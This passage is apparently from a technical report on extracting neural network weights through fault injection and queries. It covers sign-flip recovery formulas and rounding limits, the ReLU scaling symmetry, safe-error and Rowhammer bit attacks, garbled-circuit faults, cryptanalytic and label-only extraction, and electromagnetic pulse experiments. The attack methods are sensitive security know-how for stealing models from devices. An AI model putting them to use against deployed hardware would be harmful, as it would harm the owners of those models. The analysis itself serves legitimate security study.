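dw = (1/(2I)) × [dz/(z(1 − z)) − dz~/(z~(1 − z~))]

The two errors can partly cancel or add up, depending on their signs. In the worst case they add up, which gives the limit

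|dw| ≤ (1/(2|I|)) × [|dz|/(z(1 − z)) + |dz~|/(z~(1 − z~))]

This is a first-order formula, so it holds when the errors are small compared with z and 1 − z.

Take the layer from the earlier worked example, in which the true weight is 0.3, the feature is 2, and the outputs are 0.506480 and 0.236119. If the device prints three decimals, the attacker sees 0.506 and 0.236. The recovery formula gives

(1/4) × ln[(1/0.236 − 1) / (1/0.506 − 1)] = 0.2997

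The limit for two rounding errors of up to 0.0005 is 0.0012, and the actual error is about a quarter of that.

If the feature is 0.01 instead of 2, with the same weight and the same clean output, the product is 0.003 and the flip lowers the log-odds by only 0.006. The faulted probability is 0.504981, which the device prints as 0.505. The formula then gives a weight of 0.200, a third below the true value of 0.3. Near even odds, each step of 0.001 in the printed output changes the recovered weight by about 0.2, so the attacker can get 0, 0.2 or 0.4 but nothing close to 0.3.

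Rounding also causes larger errors when probabilities are near 0 or 1, because the factor 1/(z(1 − z)) grows. It is 4 at a probability of 0.5, 11 at 0.9 or 0.1, and about 1,000 at 0.999 or 0.001. In the earlier variant where the second class has a logit of 3, the first class's probabilities are 0.073799 and 0.023436. Rounded to 0.074 and 0.023, they give a weight of 0.3055. With the feature still at 2, the error rises from 0.0003 to 0.0055.

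A larger feature therefore helps only up to a point, because it also makes the product larger and pushes one of the probabilities toward 0 or 1. With a fixed number of decimals, the best case is a clean run and a faulted run that lie equally far on either side of even odds. If t is the size of the product and δ the largest error in a printed probability, the limit on the relative error of the weight is then

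δ × (2 + exp(t) + exp(−t)) / t

The worst-case relative error in the weight is smallest, at 4.5δ, when t is about 1.54 and the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18. With probabilities printed to three decimals, the attacker can therefore guarantee a weight to within about 0.2 percent at best. The attacker can look for good inputs by checking the feature and the clean probability before injecting any fault.

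Any error in the attacker's value for the feature adds to these errors. Such an error can arise even when the layers are public, because a device that runs fifty layers in 32-bit arithmetic computes slightly different features from a computer that runs them in 64-bit arithmetic or does the additions in a different order.

### Probabilities that round to 1

Floating-point outputs, unlike printed decimals, have relative rounding error. The error in z is at most δz for some small δ, so its contribution to the limit, |dz|/(z(1 − z)), is at most δ/(1 − z). This bound stays close to δ for probabilities near 0 but grows large for probabilities near 1, because floats just below 1 lie much farther apart than floats just above 0.

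The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error from rounding a number to a given format. Just below 1, neighboring floats are u apart, so a probability rounds to 1 when it is within u/2 of 1. This happens when the log-odds exceed ln(2/u), which is 8.3 for 16-bit floats, 17.3 for 32-bit and 37.4 for 64-bit. In the 16-bit format, for example, any probability above 0.99976 rounds to 1. When an output z rounds to 1, 1/z − 1 is zero, so the formula divides by zero if z is the clean output and takes the logarithm of zero if z is the faulted output.

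Rounding error becomes significant before that point. At log-odds of 15, a 32-bit probability is only about five floating-point steps below 1, so rounding by half a step changes the log-odds by 0.1.

Ordinary software reaches the limit slightly earlier. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) explains why and studies how the effect disrupts training. Standard code first subtracts the largest logit from all of them to keep the exponentials from overflowing. The largest exponential is then exactly 1, and the others add up to exp(−L), where L is the log-odds of the leading class. The total, 1 + exp(−L), rounds to 1 once exp(−L) falls below u.

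| Format | Unit roundoff u | Log-odds at which z rounds to 1 | The same in standard code | Log-odds at which small probabilities lose precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 3.9 × 10^−3 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 87 |
| 16-bit float | 4.9 × 10^−4 | 8.3 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| 32-bit float | 6.0 × 10^−8 | 17.3 | 16.6 | 87 |
| 64-bit float | 1.1 × 10^−16 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 708 |

(Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format with as many exponent bits as a 32-bit float, but only seven fraction bits.)

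The last column points to a remedy. Each of the other classes has a small probability, and the standard code computes it without adding 1 to anything, so it stays accurate long after the leading probability has reached 1. The attacker can therefore compare class j with another class k instead of subtracting z_j from 1. Since the fault changes the logit of class j but not that of class k,

w_ij = (1/(2 I_i)) × ln[(z_j × z~_k) / (z_k × z~_j)]

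Suppose the first class in the worked example has a bias of 19.6 instead of 0.1. Its logit is then 20 in the clean run and 18.8 in the faulted one. A 32-bit device outputs a probability of 1 both times, so the original formula gives 0/0. But the second class's probability rises from 2.061 × 10^−9 to 6.843 × 10^−9. The ratio is 3.320, its logarithm is 1.2, and dividing by 4 gives the weight, 0.3.

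The first-order limit for this version is 2δ/|I|, where δ is the largest relative error in any of the four probabilities. It does not grow as z_j approaches 1. The attacker can instead keep the original formula but replace 1 − z_j with the sum of all the other probabilities, which is equal in exact arithmetic. Neither version needs extra runs, as long as the device returns the full list of probabilities.

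The gain is large for 32-bit and 64-bit floats but small for 16-bit floats, which have too few exponent bits to represent very small numbers well. 16-bit floats lose precision below about 6 × 10^−5, and their smallest positive value is 6 × 10^−8 (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019, *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*). There is almost no gain for printed decimals, because a probability of 2 × 10^−9 appears as zero.

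Barron and colleagues offer corrected code that never adds 1 to the small remainder directly. It would help an attacker whose device returns the logarithms of the probabilities. When z_j is almost 1, its logarithm is about −exp(−L), which a float stores accurately, whereas the standard code returns zero. The correction would not help if the device returned ordinary probabilities, because no 32-bit float can hold a number that close to 1.

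### Adding thousands of products

So far the errors have come from the output, but the device also rounds while it computes the logit. If the computed logits are off by e in the clean run and e~ in the faulted run, the weight is off by

(e − e~) / (2I)

A neuron with n features adds n products and may round after each addition. Blanchard and colleagues analyze such sums for the exponentials in softmax. In the worst case, the relative error grows in proportion to n, but rounding errors usually have mixed signs, so it usually grows roughly as the square root of n. The same reasoning applies to the products in a logit, but because these can be negative, the error is relative to the sum of their absolute values rather than to the logit itself.

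For the 2,048 features of the ResNet-50 student, the worst-case rounding error is 2,048u, or 2.3 × 10^−13 in 64-bit arithmetic, and the typical error is about 45u, or 5 × 10^−15. For VGG-16, with 25,088 features, the typical error is 1.8 × 10^−14. In 16-bit arithmetic, 2,048u is exactly 1, so the worst-case analysis does not guarantee even one correct digit.

Part of this error cancels. If the device adds the products one after another, the two runs have identical rounding errors until they reach the flipped product. Only the additions from there on can round differently.

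Longer sums may explain why AlexNet and VGG-16, which have the most features of the eleven networks, also had larger weight errors. They do not explain the error in Inception V3, which has 2,048 features, the same number as four networks with errors of 10^−14. Small features could be the cause, since dividing by a small feature magnifies every other error. That would also fit the uniformly low errors in the biases, because a bias behaves like a weight whose feature is 1.

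A product can also be too small to change the running sum. Between 2 and 4, neighboring 16-bit floats are 0.00195 apart. If the running sum is 2.5 and the device adds 0.0005, the result rounds back to 2.5. Adding −0.0005 also gives 2.5, so the clean and faulted outputs agree and the formula returns zero. With a feature of 0.01, every weight smaller in magnitude than about 0.097 would be recovered as zero.

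Slightly larger products change the sum, but by the wrong amount. Suppose a feature of 0.01 and a weight of 0.3 give a product of 0.003, which the device adds last, to a running sum of 2.5. The result is 2.5039 instead of 2.503, and after the flip it is 2.4961 instead of 2.497. The attacker therefore calculates a product of 0.0039 and a weight of 0.39 instead of 0.3. For a product to be lost to rounding when added to 2.5, it has to be below about 10^−7 in 32-bit arithmetic and below about 2 × 10^−16 in 64-bit arithmetic.

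### Recovering every bit

The formula is exact in real arithmetic, but whether the attacker recovers the weight's exact bits depends on how large the rounding error is relative to the gap between adjacent values in the format that stores the weight.

Near 0.1, neighboring 32-bit floats lie 7.5 × 10^−9 apart. If the device stores its weights in that format and the attacker's estimate is within 10^−13 of the true weight, rounding the estimate to the nearest 32-bit float recovers every bit. Neighboring 64-bit floats near 0.1 lie only 1.4 × 10^−17 apart, so an error of up to 10^−13 in either direction leaves about 14,000 possible values, and an error of up to 10^−14 leaves about 1,400. Breier and colleagues used 64-bit floats throughout, so their results are not exact bit for bit.

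A device that stores and computes everything in 32 bits should leave the attacker with about as many candidates as a 64-bit one, because the rounding errors and the spacing of the stored weights are both proportional to u. A single pair of runs identifies all the bits only if the device computes more precisely than it stores, for example by storing weights in 16 bits and doing arithmetic in 32.

Repeating the same pair of runs does not help either, because a deterministic device makes the same rounding errors each time. Different inputs give different errors, which the attacker can average, but the remaining error shrinks only with the square root of the number of inputs. Reducing an error of 10^−14 to half the spacing of 64-bit floats near 0.1 would take around two million pairs of runs for one weight, and this would work only if the errors have no common bias.

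The attacker generally can't determine one weight at a time by simulating the device with each candidate and checking whether the output matches to the last bit. The output also depends on the last bits of all the other parameters, which are equally uncertain.

### Devices that compute with fewer bits

The 2020 paper describes an attacker who buys small devices and copies the networks inside them, but its measurements come from 64-bit simulations. Breier and colleagues wrote in 2026 that networks are normally trained with 32-bit floats, that small devices usually run them with 8-bit integers, and that many low-power microcontrollers can only do integer arithmetic. Their survey of related work lists the 2020 attack under 32- and 64-bit floats, but the errors in the 2020 paper are all for 64-bit.

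Scaling the 2020 errors by the ratio of the unit roundoffs gives a rough forecast for floating-point devices. This assumes that every step runs in the smaller format and that the features and probabilities are like those in the experiments.

| Format | Reported or scaled weight error | Spacing of stored weights near 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit float | 10^−14 to 10^−13 (reported) | 1.4 × 10^−17 |
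| 32-bit float | 5 × 10^−6 to 5 × 10^−5 (scaled) | 7.5 × 10^−9 |
| 16-bit float | 0.04 to 0.4 (scaled) | 6.1 × 10^−5 |

An attacker on a 32-bit device could not recover the weights bit for bit but would still get several decimals right, more than enough for a copy with the same accuracy. On a purely 16-bit device, the predicted error is larger than most of the weights, which start training at around 0.03 in the ResNet-50 student. Carefully chosen inputs would reduce the error, but the attacker would need more than one pair of runs per weight.

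Integer devices round much more coarsely. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, which covers the company's software for running networks on phones and other small devices, requires 8-bit integers for both the last layer's logits and the softmax output. The probabilities therefore come in steps of 1/256, and any probability above about 0.994 rounds to the largest possible value, 255/256, or about 0.996. Because the device never outputs a probability of 1, the attacker's calculation returns a wrong weight without a division by zero to signal the error.

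As shown earlier, the recovery formula fails on a device that uses 8-bit integers, because flipping the top bit of such an integer does not negate it. Rounding would make the result inexact even if the flip did negate the product. Suppose the logits are stored in steps of 0.125, so that 256 steps cover a range of 32. In the worked example, the faulted logit of −0.7 rounds to −0.75, the probabilities round to 130/256 and 58/256, and the formula gives 0.315 instead of 0.3. If the feature were 0.01, the flip would not change the rounded logit at all.

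Most weights in a large layer would resemble the second case. A weight of 0.03 and a feature of 0.5 give a product of 0.015, and flipping its sign lowers the logit by 0.03, about a quarter of a step. Roughly three flips in four would leave the logit unchanged, and the fourth would lower it by a full step, making the weight look about four times too large. Averaging over many inputs would still recover the weight, because the share of flips that change the logit depends on the size of the product. But estimating one such weight to within 10 percent would take about 300 inputs, each with its own fault, without counting the additional error from rounding the probabilities.

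The alternative, flipping each of a weight's eight bits in turn, has the same limit. If one step of the weight is 0.01 and the feature is 2, flipping the lowest bit changes the logit by 0.02. Only flips of eight steps or more, which change the logit by at least 0.16, are certain to be visible after rounding. To read the three lowest bits, the attacker needs inputs with a larger feature or a logit close to a rounding boundary.

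Devices that store weights as integers but calculate with floats are much easier to attack. NVIDIA's *Quantization Schemes*, part of the documentation for its TensorRT inference software, defines a conversion that multiplies each stored 8-bit integer by a scale, which is a 16- or 32-bit float. If a device converts its weights this way before multiplying, a sign flip negates the converted weight exactly and the original formula applies. The small number of possible weights then helps the attacker. With a scale of 0.01, an estimate of 0.370005 can only stand for the integer 37, so an error that would leave more than 300 candidates for a 32-bit weight leaves only one. The attacker doesn't need to know the scale in advance, because all the recovered weights that share it will be close to whole multiples of it.

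## Why sign flips alone do not fix hidden layers

Breier and colleagues proved exact recovery only for the last layer and left deeper layers to future work. In a hidden layer, which is any layer before the last, sign flips can determine a ReLU neuron's weights up to a single positive factor, but no number of further flips can determine that factor.

### What a flip in a hidden layer reveals

Consider a network with one hidden layer and inputs x_1 to x_n that the attacker knows. A hidden neuron has incoming weights w_1 to w_n, a bias b and a sum s. It passes ReLU(s) to the last layer, where the outgoing weight v_j connects it to class j. When s is positive, the neuron is active and adds s v_j to the logit of class j. Flipping the product x_i w_i lowers s by twice that product. If the neuron stays active, the logit of class j falls by

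2 x_i w_i v_j

The flip changes the logit of every class that the neuron feeds, so the last-layer formula does not apply, but the attacker can compare two classes. The logarithm of z_j / z_k falls by 2 x_i w_i (v_j − v_k), and dividing by 2 x_i leaves w_i (v_j − v_k). Doing the same for every input and the bias gives the neuron's incoming weights and bias, all multiplied by the same unknown number, v_j − v_k, so the attacker learns only their ratios.

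Suppose a neuron has incoming weights 1 and 2, no bias and an outgoing weight of 3, in a network whose single output can be read directly. When both inputs are 1, the neuron's sum is 3 and the output is 9. Flipping the sign of the first product changes the sum to 1 and the output to 3. Half of this drop of 6 is 3, which is the first weight times the outgoing weight.

Flipping the second product on the same input gives a misleading result. The sum becomes 1 − 2 = −1, ReLU turns it into zero, and the output falls by 9 instead of 12. The attacker needs an input that keeps the neuron active, such as x = (3, 1). The output is then 15 without the flip and 3 with it. Half the drop is 6, which is the second weight times the outgoing weight. The two results, 3 and 6, mean the second weight is twice the first.

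To check whether the neuron has switched off, the attacker can flip the product that carries the neuron's value into the last layer. On the input (1, 1), this changes the output from 9 to −9, so the neuron contributes 9. If flipping an incoming product lowers the output by exactly 9, the flip has switched the neuron off. The attacker also learns the sign of the outgoing weight, because an active ReLU neuron always has a positive value. Here the contribution is positive, so the outgoing weight is too, and only a positive factor remains unknown.

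With several hidden layers, the change passes through later ReLU neurons before reaching the output. As long as none of them switches on or off, the output changes in proportion, with one overall slope in place of v_j. In the first layer, the attacker can keep the change small by choosing a small input x_i, though this increases rounding error. In later layers, the attacker knows the incoming values only up to the factors left over from earlier layers, but any fixed choice of those factors produces a working copy.

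A digit classifier with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and ten classes has 101,770 parameters. If every hidden neuron is active on at least one input, sign flips in both layers can determine these parameters up to 128 positive scale factors, one for each hidden neuron.

### Why the factor stays hidden

Rescaling a ReLU neuron by a positive factor λ, as in the scaling symmetry described earlier, leaves the output unchanged in every run with sign flips, just as it does in clean runs. To see why, run the original and rescaled networks on the same input and flip the same signs in both:

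- Each incoming product and the bias are λ times as large in the rescaled network. A flip preserves this ratio, because −(λp) = λ(−p).
- The sum is therefore also λ times as large, whichever of its terms have the wrong sign.
- The neuron's output is λ times as large too, because ReLU(λs) = λ·ReLU(s). Flipping the sum or the output does not change the ratio.
- The next layer multiplies this output by an outgoing weight that is λ times smaller. Since (λh)(v/λ) = hv, the factor cancels, and all later values are the same in both networks.

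The argument holds for any number of flips, anywhere in the network and in any combination. An attacker who collected the outputs of every possible sign-faulted run would get identical data from both networks. Biswas and colleagues point out that leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, has the same scaling symmetry. The argument therefore applies to it too.

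The neuron in the example has incoming weights 1 and 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing weight gives 2, 4 and 1.5. The table compares the two networks on the input (1, 1).

| Run | Output with weights (1, 2) and 3 | Output with weights (2, 4) and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 × 3 = 9 | 6 × 1.5 = 9 |
| First product flipped | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 |
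| Second product flipped | 0 | 0 |
| Outgoing product flipped | −9 | −9 |
| First product overwritten with 5 | 7 × 3 = 21 | 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 |

The match in the first four rows holds even with rounding. Doubling a floating-point number only raises its exponent by one, so both networks round the same way unless a number becomes too large or too small for the format. The attacker therefore can't use rounding errors to tell a set of weights from its double.

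Only the last row distinguishes the networks, because overwriting a product with a fixed number does not preserve the ratio λ. In general, a fault f leaves the factor hidden if f(λp) = λf(p) for every positive λ. Sign flips meet this condition, as do faults that skip a product or set its sign bit to 1.

One overwriting fault per neuron would be enough to find the factor. In the example, a sign flip has shown that the first product times the outgoing weight v is 3. Overwriting the first product with 5 therefore raises the output by 5v − 3. This increase is 12, so v is 3 and the incoming weights are 1 and 2.

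If a device stores weights as 8-bit integers, there is another way to find a weight's size. Flipping the top bit of a stored 37 changes it by 128 steps, and skipping its product removes 37 steps. If the neuron stays active, the ratio of the two output changes is 128 to 37, whatever the outgoing weight is. This ratio reveals the stored integer, but the size of one step can still vary with λ.

Training also narrows the possibilities. Because rescaling a neuron leaves the network's error unchanged, gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves the difference between two quantities: the sum of the squares of the incoming weights and bias, and the sum of the squares of the outgoing weights. For the weights 1, 2 and 3, this difference is 5 − 9 = −4. An attacker who had found 2, 4 and 1.5 and knew the difference would multiply the incoming weights by μ and solve

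20μ² − 2.25/μ² = −4

which gives μ = 0.5 and the true weights. In practice the difference depends on random starting values that the attacker doesn't know. Weight decay shrinks it toward zero, so the attacker could guess zero. In the example, this guess gives weights of about 1.16 and 2.32 instead of 1 and 2.

### Signs and order

Sign flips also preserve the sign symmetry of tanh, for a similar reason. Negating a tanh neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights gives a second network that computes the same function. Each product in the neuron's sum has the opposite sign in the second network. Flipping the same product in both networks keeps the two opposite, so the sums stay opposite. Since tanh(−s) = −tanh(s), the neuron's outputs are opposite too, and the negated outgoing weights make its contribution to the next layer the same in both networks.

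For example, suppose a tanh neuron has incoming weights 1 and 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 2. With both inputs at 1, it contributes 2·tanh(1.5) = 1.810. Flipping the sign of the first product changes the contribution to 2·tanh(−0.5) = −0.924. Negating all three weights leaves both values unchanged, since −2·tanh(−1.5) = 1.810 and −2·tanh(0.5) = −0.924.

A fault that sets the sign bit to 1 does separate these two neurons. It changes the original neuron's first product from 1 to −1 but leaves the other neuron's first product at −1, so the contributions become −0.924 and 1.810. Here a data-dependent fault separates neurons that a true sign flip cannot, which is the reverse of the usual situation.

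Sign flips can, however, determine the sign of a sigmoid neuron. Its sign symmetry also changes the next layer's bias, so the two versions respond differently when the attacker flips the sign of the outgoing product.

The location of the fault settles the order of the neurons. Take the earlier network

3·ReLU(2x + 1) + 5·ReLU(x − 1)

which outputs 20 at x = 2. Suppose the attacker flips the product in whichever neuron the device computes first. If that is the neuron listed first, its sum falls to −3 and the output is 5. If the device computes the neurons in the opposite order, the output is 15. The attacker has to know which neuron the fault hits, and Breier and colleagues found that the layers and multiplications of a small network were visible in a chip's electromagnetic emissions.

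For the ten-neuron tanh network discussed earlier, knowing the order reduces the number of equivalent parameter settings from about 3.7 billion to 2^10 = 1,024, one for each combination of signs. In a ReLU network the order is also known, but each factor can still take any positive value.

### Exactness depends on public features

The scaling symmetry does not limit the attack in *SNIFF*, because the attacker knows the features that enter the last layer. If the developer instead trained a private hidden layer between the public features and the output, sign flips in the last layer would still recover its biases exactly, but would recover its weights only up to one unknown scaling factor per hidden neuron.

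The exact extraction that Breier and colleagues proved therefore depends on public features as well as sign flips. When ReLU layers before the last are private, sign flips yield at best a functionally equivalent copy. In the earlier example, the attacker could set the outgoing weight to 1 and the incoming weights to 3 and 6. This copy matches the original on every input and predicts how the device will respond to any sign flip.

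### Faults that reveal stored bits

Other fault attacks recover hidden-layer weights by revealing information about their stored bits. Rescaling a weight changes its bits, so the scaling symmetry does not prevent recovery. For example, doubling a weight stored as the integer 37 gives 74, which changes its binary form from 00100101 to 01001010.

Hector and colleagues use a safe-error attack, a technique from cryptography that depends on whether a fault has any effect. They set one bit of a stored weight to 1 and compare the output with a clean run. If the output changes, the bit must have been 0. If it doesn't, either the bit was already 1 or its effect on the output was too small to see. The attacker does not need to know the weight's input or solve an equation, so the method works in any layer.

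The choice of input matters a great deal because the models in the study use 8-bit integers throughout and report scores from 0 to 127. When one class has the full score of 127, rounding hides most changes. On a small image network with 89,440 weights, inputs that spread the score over several classes revealed an average of 55,388 bits each, compared with 1,656 for the others. Random inputs almost always gave one class the full score, so Hector and colleagues generated better ones with a search that needed only the model's outputs.

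They also inferred many of the 1s. If setting a low bit changes the output, setting a higher bit of the same weight should change it too, so if setting the higher bit has no effect, that bit is probably already 1. The number 125, for example, is 01111101 in binary. The safe-error test can reveal its two 0s, and the five 1s between them can then be inferred. With 5,000 inputs, this inference raised the share of known bits in the image network from 47 to 80 percent. The inference's error rate fell below 1 percent after a few hundred inputs.

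In simulation, about 1,500 generated inputs were enough to recover at least 90 percent of the most significant bits. But when Hector and colleagues filled in the missing bits at random, the resulting copy classified only 26 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 79.4 percent for the original.

They therefore trained the copy on 8 percent of the original training data, keeping each weight within the range that its known bits allowed. For example, if the top two bits are 0, the weight must lie between 0 and 63. The copy's accuracy rose to 75.3 percent, and its predictions matched the original's on 85.6 percent of test images. Adversarial examples designed on the copy reduced the original's accuracy to 1.8 percent, almost as low as the 0.4 percent reached with full access to the original's weights. This is fidelity extraction by the definitions of Jagielski and colleagues, even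 though it starts from the device's real bits.

The method requires one faulted run for each bit on each input, so testing all 715,520 bits on 1,500 inputs would take about 1.07 billion runs. Hector and colleagues suggest targeting only the higher bits to save time.

The idea of training around partly known weights comes from *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021). Its first stage, HammerLeak, uses Rowhammer to read memory. Whether a vulnerable memory cell flips depends on the bits stored next to it, so an attacker who monitors such cells in their own program's memory can infer bits of a neighboring program's weights. The network still computes correctly, and the attacker doesn't need to see its outputs.

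HammerLeak recovers only some of the weights' bits. In VGG-11, an image network whose 8-bit weights total 1,056 million bits, recovering 90 percent would still leave about 106 million unknown. The second stage of the attack trains a copy on at most a tenth of the training data and pulls each partly known weight toward the middle of its possible range. The copies of the residual networks, a family that includes ResNet-50, reached more than 90 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Hector and colleagues report that extracting just the top bit of each weight took 12 days on average, and that *DeepSteal* handled much larger models than a microcontroller can run.

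### Faults that bring weights to the output

*FaultyGarble*, by Hashemi, Mehta and colleagues, attacks a system designed to keep weights secret even on the user's own device. The system uses garbled circuits, a cryptographic method that lets the device run the network on encrypted values. The attack changes the operations the device performs so that a weight appears in the decrypted result.

The multiplication circuit uses AND, which gives 1 only if both bits are 1. If the neuron's input is zero, AND gives zero whatever the weight is, but XOR, which gives 1 when the two bits differ, returns the weight. For example, 101 AND 000 is 000, but 101 XOR 000 is 101. A fault that turns AND into XOR in the last layer therefore makes the output equal to a weight.

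To recover a weight in an earlier layer, the attacker also disables the later ReLU functions so that negative numbers pass through. The output is then the hidden weight multiplied by later weights that the attacker has already recovered. If the later weight is 3 and the output is 6, the hidden weight is 2.

Unlike sign flips, this attack can determine the scale, because it reveals the outgoing weights before the incoming ones. For the two networks in the table above, the first step would output 3 for one and 1.5 for the other. The number of faults is proportional to the number of parameters, regardless of the network's depth. The attacker must be able to change the type of an operation, not just a number. Hashemi and colleagues analyze only layers without biases.

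### Extraction from queries alone

Query attacks recover almost the same information about ReLU neurons as sign flips do. Carlini and colleagues search for critical points, which are inputs where exactly one hidden neuron switches between active and inactive. The slope of the network's output changes suddenly at such a point. For the neuron with incoming weights 1 and 2 and outgoing weight 3, the slope changes by 3 along the first input and 6 along the second. The sign flips gave the same two numbers, which determine the incoming weights only up to a common factor.

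A critical point does not show on which side the neuron is active. The functions 3·ReLU(s) and 3·ReLU(−s) have the same change of slope at s = 0 because their difference, 3s, has a constant slope. For layers after the first, Carlini and colleagues generally had to try every combination of signs, so the time grew exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer. Their attack recovered a one-hidden-layer digit classifier with 100,480 parameters from about 3 million queries, with a worst-case output error of 2^−25. Their deepest network had three hidden layers with at most 20 neurons each.

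*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) removed the exponential search for signs. Its main method changes the input slightly in a direction that strongly affects one neuron. The change reaches the output only if the neuron is active, because ReLU blocks it otherwise. Other neurons add noise, so the method combines evidence from about 200 inputs per neuron. On a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, the attack found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The earlier approach would have had to search through 2^256 combinations for each layer.

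An attacker could answer the same question directly with a sign flip. The attacker picks an input on one side of the critical point and flips the sign of the product that carries the neuron's value to the next layer. If the effect of the flip can reach the output, the output changes only if the neuron is active. One faulted run per neuron, or 2,048 in all, could replace the statistical test. Sign flips may therefore be more useful in hidden layers as a supplement to query attacks than as a complete method.

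In both of these query attacks, the attacker sees numerical outputs. *Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work in the same setting extended practical extraction from three hidden layers to eight.

### Label-only attacks in 2026

Several attacks published in 2026 use only the class the network chooses and follow the boundary between two classes in input space. In a ReLU network, this boundary consists of flat pieces and bends where a hidden neuron switches on or off. The angle of the bend gives information about that neuron's incoming weights, again up to a factor.

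Ito and colleagues were the first to carry out the whole attack on trained deep networks using only labels. They set the unknown factor by convention, scaling each hidden neuron's incoming weights to length one. Their copies agreed with the originals on more than 98 percent of 100,000 random inputs. In a separate test of the sign-finding step, they found 506 of 510 signs on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons.

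In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) cut the time needed to sort 2,000 bends by neuron from an estimated 847 hours to about one minute. They also extended label-only attacks to convolutional networks that keep only the largest value in each small region. Tang and colleagues recovered every sign in two networks where an earlier method would have left 2^52 and 2^82 combinations to try.

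The results are not directly comparable, because some experiments gave the attacker more than labels.

| Work | Network | Recovered | Information beyond labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ito and colleagues | Four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons | All neurons except dead and almost-dead ones | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Four hidden layers of 64 neurons | Unsigned weights of two layers and of 26 neurons in the third | None |
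| Chen and colleagues | LeNet-5, a small image network | Both convolutional layers | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Three hidden layers of 256 neurons and one of 64 | Unsigned weights of the first layer and of 238 neurons in the second | Gradients |
| Tang and colleagues | Three hidden layers of 96 neurons and one of 32 | All 320 signs | Earlier layers and unsigned weights |
| Tang and colleagues | Eight hidden layers of 64 neurons | All 512 signs | The same, plus the exact direction of the class boundary |
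| Biswas and colleagues | Two CIFAR-10 classifiers | Copies with 56 and 58 percent label agreement | Gradients, hidden values and true weights |

High label agreement does not show that an attack has found the right parameters. When Biswas and colleagues ran their sign search without access to the true weights, it found fewer correct signs, but the copies of small networks still agreed closely with the originals.

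The number of queries also rises quickly with depth. In the network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, Chen and colleagues needed about 21 million queries for the first layer, 1.8 billion for the second and 4.9 billion for 26 of the 64 neurons in the third. A sign-flip attack on the same network would take roughly 17,000 faults, about one per parameter, although each fault requires control over the hardware.

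Query attacks also depend on precise arithmetic. The largest weight errors that Chen and colleagues report for this network are between 5 × 10^−14 and 1.4 × 10^−11, far below the rounding error of 32-bit floats. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found that 64-bit arithmetic was enough for their network with eight hidden layers, but expected much deeper networks to need higher precision. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) conclude that such attacks do not apply to the larger convolutional networks they studied, which compute with 16-bit floats.

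Qaiss and colleagues examined power measurements as an alternative and found that depth and rounding also make recovery difficult with this method. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed 5,000 measurements to match the original's accuracy for a network with eight layers and 20,000 for one with 11. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers by their count, 200,000 were not enough. They consider recovering every exact weight under realistic conditions an open problem.

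## What real devices allow and how the attack is blocked

Nobody appears to have carried out the sign-flip attack on a physical device. Breier and colleagues simulated all the faults in their 2020 experiments by negating weights in software. Their only hardware measurement was of timing: they recorded the electromagnetic emissions of a microcontroller running a small network and could distinguish each layer and, within one neuron, each of 20 multiplications. An attacker could use such a recording to decide when to inject a fault, but recording the emissions does not disturb the chip.

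Later papers disagree about whether the attack was simulated or carried out on a physical chip. In their 2024 survey, Potluri and Koushanfar write that it used electromagnetic faults, which is wrong and may come from a misreading of the timing measurement. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) lists the attack among studies of physical chips and does not mention the simulation. Hector and colleagues correctly describe the evidence as simulated, as does *The Weight of a Bit*, whose authors include Breier and Hou, two of the original five.

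### One pulse, two million wrong bits

*The Weight of a Bit* shows that a real fault can change far more than a single sign bit. Breier and colleagues loaded the weights of four image networks into a memory chip, one 4-megabyte piece at a time, and hit the chip with a single electromagnetic pulse for each piece. They then read the damaged weights back and ran the network on a separate graphics processor. They tested 352 pieces in four number formats. On average, a pulse changed between 6 and 7.5 percent of the bits, or at least two million bits when the chip was full.

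The number of wrong bits was similar in all four formats, but the effect on accuracy differed. The table shows the results for VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16. Before the fault, VGG-11 classified about 68 percent of the test images correctly in every format, compared with 0.1 percent expected from random guessing.

| Weight format | Bits changed, average over all networks | Accuracy after a fault in the first layers | In the middle | At the end |
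|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 5.97% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| 16-bit float | 6.07% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
| 8-bit integer | 7.51% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| 4-bit integer | 6.15% | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |

Floating-point weights fared badly because of their exponents. When all the exponent bits are 1 and the fraction is not zero, the value is "not a number", and so is any sum that includes it. A pulse turned about 1.3 percent of the 32-bit weights and 0.1 percent of the 16-bit ones into such values, and other weights became enormous. An 8-bit integer always stays between −128 and 127, which limits the damage from each wrong weight.

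The paper's headline accuracy of about 70 percent for 8-bit VGG-11 applies only to faults in the middle of the network. One layer there takes up 98 megabytes, so a pulse changed only about 0.6 percent of its weights. The same pulse in the first layers destroyed the network's accuracy. 8-bit ResNet-50 kept 5 percent accuracy after a fault in the middle and 49 percent after one at the end.

Even the mildest of these faults is useless for parameter recovery. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the last layer of the ResNet-50 student would fill 2 percent of the memory chip. At the average rate, a pulse would turn about 260 of the layer's 20,490 parameters into invalid numbers, or about 26 in each class. Every logit would then be invalid, and the attacker would have no probabilities to put into the formula. With 8-bit weights, the device would still produce probabilities, but they would reflect hundreds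 of unknown changes in each class.

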